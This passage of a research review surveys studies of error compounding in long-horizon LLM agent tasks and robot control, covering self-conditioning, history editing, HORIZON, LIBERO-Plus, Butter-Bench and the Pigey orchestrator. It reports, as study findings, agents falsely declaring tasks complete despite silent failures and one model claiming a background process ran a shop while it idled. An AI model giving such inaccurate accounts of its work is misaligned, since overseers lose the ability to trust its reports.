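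These differences don't guarantee that a coding agent's errors stay small. The favourable result for discrete actions applies to tasks like those in the demonstrations, and a year of changes to one large program may resemble nothing in the training data. Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. The differences remove the theoretical reason to expect exponential growth, but experiments are needed to show how errors actually grow.

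Like coding agents, research agents take discrete actions, but they have fewer safeguards. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check a solution, but that developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. An agent that picks the wrong question may therefore have had little training in noticing the mistake, and it has no test it can run to detect it.

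## Experiments that lengthen the task and hold the rest fixed

Two groups have run experiments close to the kind Zhao recommends. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task from identical steps, varied the number of steps, and planted errors in the record of earlier ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened more realistic tasks in four domains, including simulated robotics, and sorted the failures into categories.

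### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model can carry out a long plan, separately from whether it can devise one. They therefore gave each model everything it needed. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Every turn required the same lookup and addition. If the first two words were "doubt" (−64) and "alone" (46), the correct answers would be −64 and then −18.

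The main test used seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 family (4 to 27 billion), with 100 conversations for each model. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its conversations. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

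Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversations went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one wrong total did not by itself make every later turn count as wrong.

They also tested the parts of the task separately. Models could look up words, or add pairs of numbers, almost perfectly over long conversations. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers that the user supplied directly, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

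### Planting errors in the history

The fall in accuracy could have come from the conversation getting longer or from it filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm by itself. A longer history can also hurt on more realistic tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a study of web agents. Their success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history, although the model still had access to the relevant information.

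As Sinha and colleagues raised the share of wrong answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a string of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

This test is strong because the researchers set the error rate themselves. In ordinary records of agents at work, an early mistake often precedes later ones, but a hard task could cause both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about the evidence that errors become more likely after a first one, and describes the work of Sinha and colleagues as the closest to an intervention. Other researchers have measured the association. For example, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that an error at one step of a model's reasoning makes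 an error at the next step more likely.

It is harder to say how often self-conditioning causes failures in real agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues went through another group's notes on failed runs, looking for agents that repeated their mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a shopping benchmark) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation) fit this description. These are judgements about written notes, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it has no alternative to try rather than because of self-conditioning.

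### What reduced the effect

Larger models handled long tasks better, but they did not handle earlier errors better. Given an error-free history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) had near-perfect accuracy at turn 100, but all three became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking mode on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text, and that each turn may get a fresh start because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models can ignore those answers in this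 task because all the words are still in the conversation and can be added up again. An agent that has spent a day editing a program can't ignore its earlier work as easily.

Asking a model to think step by step did not work as well. Gemma 3 models still made more errors when the history contained errors, although this test is weaker evidence because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning into the history.

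Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single answer. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than six words at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Self-checking had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before each new step and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks added so much text that the models reached their length limit sooner and then failed more abruptly. Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors during the checks.

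Limiting the visible history to the most recent turns helped more. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer with this limit, and it did better the fewer turns it was shown. This fix suits the task unusually well because each step requires only the latest total and the next word. Taking a majority vote among several answers made little difference.

### When the error is still in the world

An agent can forget an old mistake while its effects remain in a file or database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze runs at 319 points where an agent had stored a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They then edited the history, left the stored data unchanged, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over.

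One edit added a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value. The new model then got 66% of its next two or three targets right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. Another edit rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have stored the correct value originally. This lowered the score from 50% with the unedited history to 44%.

The correct value was in the history in both cases, so its presence alone was not enough. The rewritten history may have made that part of the plan look finished, so the new model had no reason to return to it. But the note was also written in the user's name, which may have given it extra weight. Most runs used all 24 allowed steps, so part of the difference could be due to unfinished work.

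In a second test, on simulated everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both the history and the database. A message saying that a database write had succeeded helped only if the write had taken effect. When it had, the message raised the success rate on the whole task from 38% to 49%. When it had not, the success rate was 28% with that message and 45% with a message saying that the write had failed.

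Agents also produced false records without any editing. The frozen points in the first test came from a set of 1,350 runs. Agents declared the task done in 1,074 of these runs. More than a third of those (393) were silent failures, in which the data still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set.

### Which part of a long task gives way

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Sinha and colleagues had used, again without reasoning. The model processed 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record, add two figures and flag any record it had seen before. Serval scored the three tasks separately in 20 runs.

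The model never lost count in 8,000 steps, but it got worse at recognising repeats. Its hazard rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Part of this rise came from the design of the test, because repeats from 150 or 300 records back are the hardest to recognise and can occur only late in a run. The model missed repeats from 5 or 40 records back no more often in the second half than in the first. But across all runs, it wrongly flagged 39 new records as repeats in the second half, compared with one in the first. A task whose steps look uniform can still get harder as it goes on, which would look the same as a decline in the model.

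Serval then added 10 to the count in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning, because the model carried that one error forward without making new ones. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

However, reminders can make performance worse. When the task rules were repeated before every record, the model made its first error in recognising repeats within 25 steps in every run. It also lost count in every run with irrelevant text before every record.

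*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from having a model work through MD5, a standard checksum algorithm, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents this result as evidence against the pessimism of Sinha and colleagues.

### HORIZON: four domains, two ways to lengthen a task

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the smallest number of actions that could complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website, for example, takes at least eight actions. The researchers raise this minimum in two ways. Depth extension adds necessary steps inside a task, such as checking a file's permissions before changing them. Breadth extension joins separate tasks into one request, such as stacking some cubes and then moving a sphere into line. They call each increase an extension level.

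The paper tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks, in 3,132 runs. The appendix counts 1,995 failures and 1,137 successes, although a caption mistakenly describes all of the roughly 3,100 runs as failures.

| Domain | Main method of lengthening | Runs | Success rate | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Breadth | 767 | 24.1% | Planning 74.9%, environment 11.3% |
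| Operating system | Depth | 2,146 | 40.3% | Planning 36.7%, instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3% |
| Database | Depth | 84 | 36.9% | Planning 79.3%, false assumption 7.5% |
| Simulated robot | Breadth | 135 | 42.2% | Planning 94.9% |

The overall success rates are a poor guide to which domain is hardest, because they depend on how many long tasks each domain contains. The curves of success against extension level are a better guide. Wang and colleagues report that success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after very little lengthening, while operating-system and database tasks kept moderate success rates until later levels. After the drop, the two models did almost equally badly in these three domains.

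Success rates on the robot tasks fell most at the first increase in length. GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest level, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. These figures are all rounded multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from nine tasks run three times each.

### Why the robot tasks failed so early

The robot success rates fall much faster than they would if each task succeeded or failed independently. If GPT-5-mini completes one short task 93% of the time, it should complete two unrelated ones about 86% of the time. It would take about 12 short tasks to bring the rate down to 41%. The samples are small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that joining the tasks created problems that none of them had alone.

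For example, in one run the plan had the right arm grasp a cube, then move to a second cube and grasp again while still holding the first.

Wang and colleagues gave the model the positions of three coloured cubes and four possible actions: return to the starting position, move a gripper to a given place, grasp, and release. The model wrote a complete plan, and the simulator executed it from start to finish. The model received no images or reports during execution, so it could not correct any mistakes and was not running an agent loop.

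The steep drop is therefore evidence about planning without feedback. It doesn't show how quickly a robot like Spot would fail, since Spot's orchestrator gets a report after each action. The lack of feedback also helps explain why 95% of the robot failures were planning errors, because a model that sees nothing during a run has little opportunity to misread its surroundings.

Feedback does not eliminate this kind of mistake, though. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer, which then blocked the way to the bowl. In longer sequences, small failures and recovering from them used up more and more of the robot's limited number of actions.

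### How reliable are the failure labels?

HORIZON has seven failure categories. Four are "process-level", which means that the failure arises as the run unfolds:

- **Environment:** something changes or goes wrong outside the agent, or the agent misses a change.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- **Planning error:** the agent chooses the wrong steps or puts them in the wrong order.
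- **History error accumulation:** the agent builds on its own earlier mistakes.

The other three are "design-level", reflecting limits in how developers built the agent:

- **Memory limitation:** earlier information no longer fits in the agent's memory.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent ignores a constraint, often one that is still in its memory.
- **False assumption:** the agent treats something as true without checking it.

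A robot that tries to stack blocks before clearing a space for them has made a planning error. A database agent that fails to exclude deleted records from an early table, and then uses that table for every later analysis, shows history error accumulation.

A language model assigned most of the labels. To check them, Wang and colleagues measured agreement on 40 failed runs with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 between two experts but, surprisingly, higher between the model and one expert, at 0.84. The researchers calibrated the model before using it, so it may have picked up one person's habits. The 40 runs are also only 2% of the failures, too few to test the rarer categories.

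The paper classes 72.5% of failures as process-level and 27.5% as design-level. In its appendix, however, design-level failures make up 20.8% of the GPT model's 1,145 failures and 6.6% of the Claude model's 850, or about 15% overall. No weighting of the two models could produce 27.5%, because both shares are lower. The Claude model's categories also add up to 102%, and one caption lists the models as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are older than the ones in the main text.

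Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer, with planning and memory problems coming to dominate. But the paper breaks down the failure categories only by domain and by model, not by task length, so its published figures don't establish the change. Wang and colleagues also name catastrophic forgetting as a dominant problem, but according to the same figures it can account for at most 2.5% of the GPT model's failures and 4.4% of the Claude model's.

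### Can HORIZON compare domains?

HORIZON's curves show only that, within each domain, these models failed much more often on the longer tasks. Comparing domains is harder because an extension level means something different in each. It typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task and two or three filters to a database query. On the web or in robotics, it adds a whole new task. The early drops in those two domains may partly reflect these larger increases. It is also unclear how the database tasks were extended, because the main text associates them with depth and a figure caption associates them with breadth.

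The choice of starting tasks may also exaggerate the decline. For the web and operating-system tests, Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a first run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the model's success rate would likely fall on a second run even if the tasks stayed the same length.

The failure profiles also depend heavily on the model. On operating-system tasks, the GPT model's failures were mostly planning errors (57.7%) and memory limitations (24.6%), while the Claude model had mostly environment failures (44.3%) and instruction failures (23.4%). The labelled database and robot failures all come from the GPT model, so comparing them with failures in the other domains mixes differences between models with differences between domains.

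HORIZON includes neither large codebases nor research projects. Its operating-system tasks are the closest to coding, but they are small jobs such as counting how often the word "error" appears in a set of log files. They don't show what happens when an agent has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier changes to a large program.

### Compounding errors in data analysis

History error accumulation is the HORIZON category closest to compounding error, but it accounts for only 0.1% of the operating-system failures, or about one run, and none elsewhere. The labelling rules may explain this, because they focus on the point where a run goes wrong. If an early planning error spoils everything after it, the run may count as a planning error instead.

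*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, reports a very different result. Its largest category of long-task failure was "cascade errors", turns in which the agent's work is correct in itself but relies on a wrong result from an earlier turn. The three long-task categories together accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and a larger share for some other models. OpenAI's Codex assigned the labels, and a human audit found a kappa of 0.75. Data analysis is much closer to research than HORIZON's shell tasks are, so compounding errors may be more common there. But the two benchmarks define their categories too differently for their percentages to show this.

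### Longer tasks on newer models

Newer models also tend to do worse on longer tasks, although the longer tasks in the benchmarks that show this also differ in other ways. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents operate a computer across several applications. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take less than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes. With partial credit, those two models each scored about 49% across the benchmark, which means that many failed runs contained a good deal of correct work.

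The scaffold can change how steeply performance falls as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one physical event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The same model running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold declined the least of the systems compared.

*StoreBench* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Agents run a simulated online shop, either in short tests or for a whole year, and most models scored higher over the year. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, rose from 0.67 to 0.97, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.70 to 0.98. The year-long runs also used a different scaffold, with extended reasoning and automatic summaries of the history, so the improvement can't be attributed to the longer task. But the results show that scores don't always fall when a task is longer.

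The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose score fell from 0.55 to 0.50. In four of its nine year-long runs, it claimed that a background process was running the shop and then waited instead of acting. Those runs averaged about 0.1, while the other five averaged 0.80. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well overall, but in one of its nine runs it declared the job complete and stopped about halfway through the year.

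## Controlled tests of robots

Unlike HORIZON's simulated robot, most robots observe the results of their actions as they work. Researchers have mostly tested such robots one layer at a time. They give a vision-language-action model a short instruction and let it move an arm, or they give a language model a robot that takes almost no skill to control. One 2026 experiment also ran both layers together on a real arm, which makes it easier to tell which one fails.

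### Small changes to a familiar scene

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as picking up a can of alphabet soup. Several vision-language-action models succeed at more than 95% of them. However, developers often train these models on demonstrations from nearly the same scenes, so a high score may mean only that a model has memorised those scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten open models on LIBERO while changing one part of the simulation at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the amount of image noise, or the arrangement of objects (by moving the target or placing distracting objects beside it).

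The table gives success rates in percent for five of the ten models.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
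| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

The paper's abstract reports that performance fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, including changes to the camera position and the arm's starting pose, but this is true of only some models. Six of the ten started above 94%. Three of those fell below 30% when the camera moved, and one, π0, did so when the arm started in a different pose. In the remaining cases, success rates were between 31% and 60%. Some of the camera changes were also larger than "modest" suggests. Some positions were twice as far away as the original, and others were rotated up to 75 degrees around the scene. These changes are larger than an accidental knock to a tripod would cause, though a person would still find the task easy from the new positions.

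A camera on the arm's wrist helped a great deal. It moves with the hand, so its close-up view stays much the same when the outside camera moves or the lights change. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. When they blacked out every image, success rates fell almost to zero.

Five of the models performed almost as well with distracting objects on the table, so they had some way of singling out the target. But performance dropped significantly when the target itself was in a different place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where to reach.

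Rewording the instruction lowered success rates by 25 percentage points on average, less than most other changes did. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and fell substantially only on the group of long tasks. They then kept the scene the same but changed the request, asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object, which would look like a success to anyone who didn't know what had been requested.

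The paper's claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely goes further than its results. Rewording the instructions lowered π0's score by 33 points and the older OpenVLA's by 50, but it would not have affected a model that ignored language. The results fit a narrower claim, that a model can learn to ignore the instruction when the image already shows what the task is.

More varied training recovered some of the lost performance. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from altered scenes. On their final benchmark, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. In theory, errors can grow exponentially when an arm starts away from the demonstrated path, but the benchmark records only success or failure, so it can't show whether they did.

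### Several changes at once

A kitchen differs from a training scene in many ways at the same time. To see how changes combine, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six changes and under each pair of them. Let s₀ be the success rate in the original scene, s₁ and s₂ the rates under each change alone, and s₁₂ the rate under both. If each change independently removed a share of the successes, then

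s₁₂ / s₀ = (s₁ / s₀) × (s₂ / s₀)

If the two changes act independently, a model that keeps 80% of its successes with image noise and 60% with a moved camera should keep 48% with both. Fei and colleagues define a "compositionality gap" as the covariance between the two changes among successful runs, which is negative exactly when the model keeps fewer successes with both changes than multiplying the separate rates predicts. They report that the gap was consistently negative, so a pair of changes did more harm than their separate effects would predict. HORIZON's joined robot tasks showed a similar effect.

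*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2026) extended such tests to 12 models and to changes from up to three categories at once. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category to 2.9 with three. Of the 36 pairings of a model with a set of changes, 34 scored 17.7 or less. The sets also differed in which changes they contained, which may explain some of the fall. Scores were already low with one category, so the results show little about how steeply a stronger model's score would fall.

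VLA-GAUGE also shows that LIBERO scores predict little about how models perform on other tests. The model SimpleVLA-RL had a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO but scored 8.0% on VLA-GAUGE without further training. Across all 12 models, the average was 32.9% on familiar kinds of tasks and 7.2% on unfamiliar ones. Nine of the 12 scored zero on unfamiliar tasks that required combining skills.

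Xiao and colleagues then trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on examples chosen to match its weaknesses. Its robustness score under one combination of changes rose by 31.8 points in scenes held back from training. Training on LIBERO-Plus data, which introduces one change at a time, added only 10.9 points, although it supplied more successful demonstrations. Training on changes one at a time apparently does not prepare a model well for several at once.

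### Longer tasks and partial progress

These tests all start from scenes the models know or scenes built to resemble them. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used new simulated scenes to test five models trained only on recordings of real robots. Each model attempted each of 120 tasks ten times. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of runs.

Every model's success rate fell as the number of subtasks rose, though not steadily. π0.5 did better on tasks with seven subtasks than on somewhat shorter ones, because of a single task in which it put cubes and blocks in a bin. The benchmark also rates each task's difficulty by its number of subtasks and the hardest skill it requires. π0.5 succeeded in 29.7% of runs on simple tasks, 31.5% on moderate ones and 13.5% on complex ones.

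RoboLab also gives partial credit for steps such as grasping an object, holding it over the right place and dropping it there. π0.5 averaged 0.44 out of 1 on complex tasks. The 13.5% of runs that succeeded scored 1 each, so the failed runs must have averaged about 0.35. That is roughly what a run would earn for putting one of three objects in a bin and making no progress with the other two. Many failures were therefore partial, but the average doesn't reveal whether the robot failed near the end or stalled early. This means it doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' inference that current models often understand part of a task but fail in the final stages.

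Scoring only the final state can also hide mistakes. In one run that counted as a success, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin, then picked up an orange it should have left alone and put it in the bin. RoboLab logs such events separately.

RoboLab's results qualify those of LIBERO-Plus in two ways. First, wording clearly mattered in unfamiliar scenes, where π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3% when the instructions became vague. Second, on two easy tasks, π0.5 coped well with changes that had made other models fail. It succeeded in at least 90% of runs under every lighting change and in 85% when the outside camera was moved, but in only 60% when the wrist camera was moved. A model that relies on its wrist camera is less affected by changes elsewhere but is vulnerable to changes in that camera's view.

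X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) introduces a simulated benchmark of 44 harder tasks, including ones that require tool use, memory or two-armed coordination. Each task is divided into subtasks, which a program checks one by one. The company, which builds robots, trained four models on demonstrations of the tasks recorded in a plain simulated booth, then varied the surroundings. The best model succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those of training and 34.3% of the time in new ones. The gap was especially large on tasks that required language reasoning, memory or fine manipulation.

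Both benchmarks offer evidence that simulated scores carry over to real robots. X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results for a model trained only on real data. Yang and colleagues found that RoboLab ranks four models in the same order as a real-world contest. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24, so this match is encouraging but weak support.

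None of these systems had an orchestrator. The vision-language-action model had to interpret the instruction, find the object and move the arm, so a failure in any of the tests could have come from any of those three tasks. To study the orchestrator on its own, researchers have to make the robot's movements trivial.

### A language model in charge of a simple robot

Butter-Bench tests language models on a wheeled robot that has a camera and a tray but no arms. The model drives the robot through tools that turn it, send it to a point on a map, take photographs, message people and return it to its charger. Ordinary navigation software does the rest. Sharrock and colleagues ran six models on six tasks in October 2025, five times each. Three people also controlled the robot remotely with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

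| Task | What the robot had to do | Successes, all models (of 30 runs) | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Go to the exit and approach the delivered packages | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Say which package probably held butter | 13 | 80% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the user had left the marked desk, then ask or keep looking | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the user had taken the butter | 3 | 20% | 67% |
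| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| Whole delivery | Fetch the butter, hand it over and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 8 | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, averaging 40%, while people averaged 95%. That gap is far too large to be luck, but the ranking of the models is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 37%, one fewer success in 30 runs. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specially for robots, scored 27%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training did not help, but the model had only four fewer successes than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

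None of the six models noticed in any of its five trials that the user was absent. Five failures are weak evidence about any one model, since a model that noticed 40% of the time would still miss five in a row about 8% of the time. Thirty failures across six models are much stronger evidence of a common weakness. However, the prompt may have contributed to the failures. It said that people in the office were very busy and that the robot should ask questions only if a task required it, which could also have discouraged models from checking that the user had taken the butter. Grok 4, for instance, announced a delivery and set off for the charger six seconds later.

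The waiting task was hard for people too. They succeeded 67% of the time according to the paper's results, but its discussion of limitations gives a success rate of 50% for tasks that depend on confirmation. Some of the difficulty came from the messaging system.

Models also failed at the spatial tasks, which did not require consulting anyone. In the planning task, they repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because the robot drifted round a corner during failed attempts and ended up within range. In another task, Claude had already identified the right package when it turned the robot for a better look. It turned too far, overcorrected, lost sight of the packages and gave up. The run counted as a failure, although checking before answering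 is usually good practice.

In these tests, difficulty depended more on what a task required than on how many stages it had. The whole delivery was the longest task but not the hardest. Four of the six models completed it in two runs out of five, a higher success rate than they had in the separate test of waiting for confirmation. The whole delivery had no absent user and no four-metre limit, and the robot could ask up to ten clarifying questions.

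In the most serious accident, which happened outside the scored runs, a model tried to warn people about some stairs, steered the robot closer to photograph them, and drove it over the edge. The robot had earlier tried to drive down stairs and stopped doing so once the developers told the model that it had wheels, but models still often failed to distinguish stairs from ramps. In the accident, the model identified a danger and chose a reasonable response, but misjudged how far the robot would move. Unlike a coding agent inspecting a file, a robot has to move to get a better look, so gathering information can itself cause irreversible damage.

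In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 3.5 repeatedly failed to reach a faulty charger as the battery ran down. After more than twenty attempts by its own count, it was writing pages of mock diagnoses and song lyrics instead of trying anything new. This looks like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, but it happened only once and nobody tested the cause. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behavior with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

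The robot took so little skill to drive that the orchestrator caused nearly all of the failures in Butter-Bench. The models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Even in 2025, the scores may not have reflected how robots on sale performed. Sharrock and colleagues point out that companies were using much smaller models as orchestrators, such as one with 7 billion parameters at the robot maker Figure, partly because small models respond faster.

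### Both layers on a real arm

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) tested a much newer orchestrator on a robot that is harder to control. Claude Opus 4.7 directed a Franka arm, a common research robot, through a system called Pigey. Claude could call on two executors, π0.5 and a grasp planner, which finds an object in the camera image, computes a grip and plans a path for the arm. Neither executor received new training.

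Pigey checks every grasp before continuing. A sensor measures how far the gripper has closed, and if the gripper is empty, the software marks the attempt as failed even if the executor reported success. Claude also looks at a new image from the wrist camera. After a failed grasp, Claude looks at the scene again and retries, and after a second failure it hands the job to π0.5. It must look at the table again before it can declare the task finished.

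Galanti and colleagues tested each executor alone and the full system on the same 30 tasks, with five trials per task. In one task that needed world knowledge, the robot had to pick out an ingredient for ratatouille from a table holding an aubergine, a doll, a cup, glue and a computer mouse.

| Kind of task | Trials | π0.5 alone | Grasp planner alone | With orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pick-and-place | 20 | 95% | 80% | 100% |
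| World knowledge | 20 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Choosing by a property, such as size | 20 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Several steps | 20 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Spatial relations | 20 | 20% | 75% | 100% |
| Obstacles and safety | 20 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Recovery from interference | 20 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Long memory | 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

π0.5 could move a named object almost every time but never found the object when it had to work out which one was meant. It made nearly the same motion whether the request was for something vegetarian or something dangerous. This matches the swapped-target result from LIBERO-Plus, now with a newer model and a physical arm.

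Adding the orchestrator raised the world knowledge score from 0% to 100%, but any capable language model in the system might have produced most of that gain. The grasp planner reached 90% without an orchestrator, because it already uses Gemini Robotics-ER to find the object that fits a description. The orchestrator's own contribution is clearer in the lower half of the table, where both executors usually failed on their own. When the doll was missing, for instance, Claude inferred that it was under a box, moved the box and looked again.

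In plain pick-and-place, the grasp planner alone missed 4 times in 20 because it kept following its plan after a slip. The full system, which could retry or switch to a second executor, succeeded all 20 times. This gain is consistent with the effect of retrying. If a fifth of attempts fail, a sensor catches every miss, and each retry has the same chance as the first attempt, a single retry raises the success rate from 80% to 96%.

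Galanti and colleagues also recorded the first error that each failed run did not recover from. Of π0.5's 125 failures, 86 began with the wrong object, 38 with faulty reasoning or planning, and only one with a bad grip. Of the grasp planner's 77 failures, 65 began with faulty reasoning or planning. These results suggest that the systems failed mainly at deciding what to do. But counting first errors understates problems with movement, because a run in which the robot reaches for the wrong object doesn't test whether it would have dropped the right one. The tasks were also designed to expose missing reasoning in motions that the robot could already perform.

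The full system failed in only four of 150 trials, but this result may overstate its reliability. Pigey's prompt included general strategies that closely match the test categories, such as moving an object that might hide the target, ranking objects by size, and recording positions to restore them later. Pigey also had tools for looking away from the table and back, which the memory test required. The arm worked at one table with familiar sorts of objects, while a home would present problems for which nobody had written a strategy.

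The results in simulation were much lower. On LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO, π0.5 alone averaged 12.8% and Pigey 53.3%. The gain came partly from better planning and partly from hand-written controllers for grasping and placing, which the simulated version of Pigey had and π0.5 alone lacked. Galanti and colleagues then tried seven language models as the orchestrator, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, and the averages ranged only from 44.3% to 53.3%. If planning caused most of the remaining failures, a better planner should have made a larger difference. The narrow range suggests that many of these failures came from parts that all versions shared, such as the executors, the object detector or the design of the tools.

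The weak point differed between the two tests on physical robots. In Butter-Bench, the 2025 orchestrators failed even though they had hardly any movement to control. In the other test, a 2026 orchestrator with good sensors and retries handled nearly everything on one table, while its simulated counterpart, which had less dependable executors, still failed about half the time. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the drawer, described earlier, shows that the newest models still make planning errors.

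### Detecting a failure while it happens

Two of Pigey's four failures were silent. Its gripper sensor is a good check on whether the hand is holding anything, but most of what can go wrong in a long task has no such sensor. An object resting on the table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after the arm has lifted, and correct once the robot has put it down, so a detector needs information about what the robot was trying to do.

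In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (June 2026) described a detector built around this idea. At each step, a model trained on video and robot recordings uses the current camera images and the robot's next planned actions to predict a compressed description of what the cameras should see next. A second, smaller model uses the sequence of predictions so far to score how likely the run is to fail. Its training runs are labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. The system raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that changes during the run. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs, so that under certain assumptions the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm stays below a chosen limit.

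The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Simulated benchmark | Average length of a successful run | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
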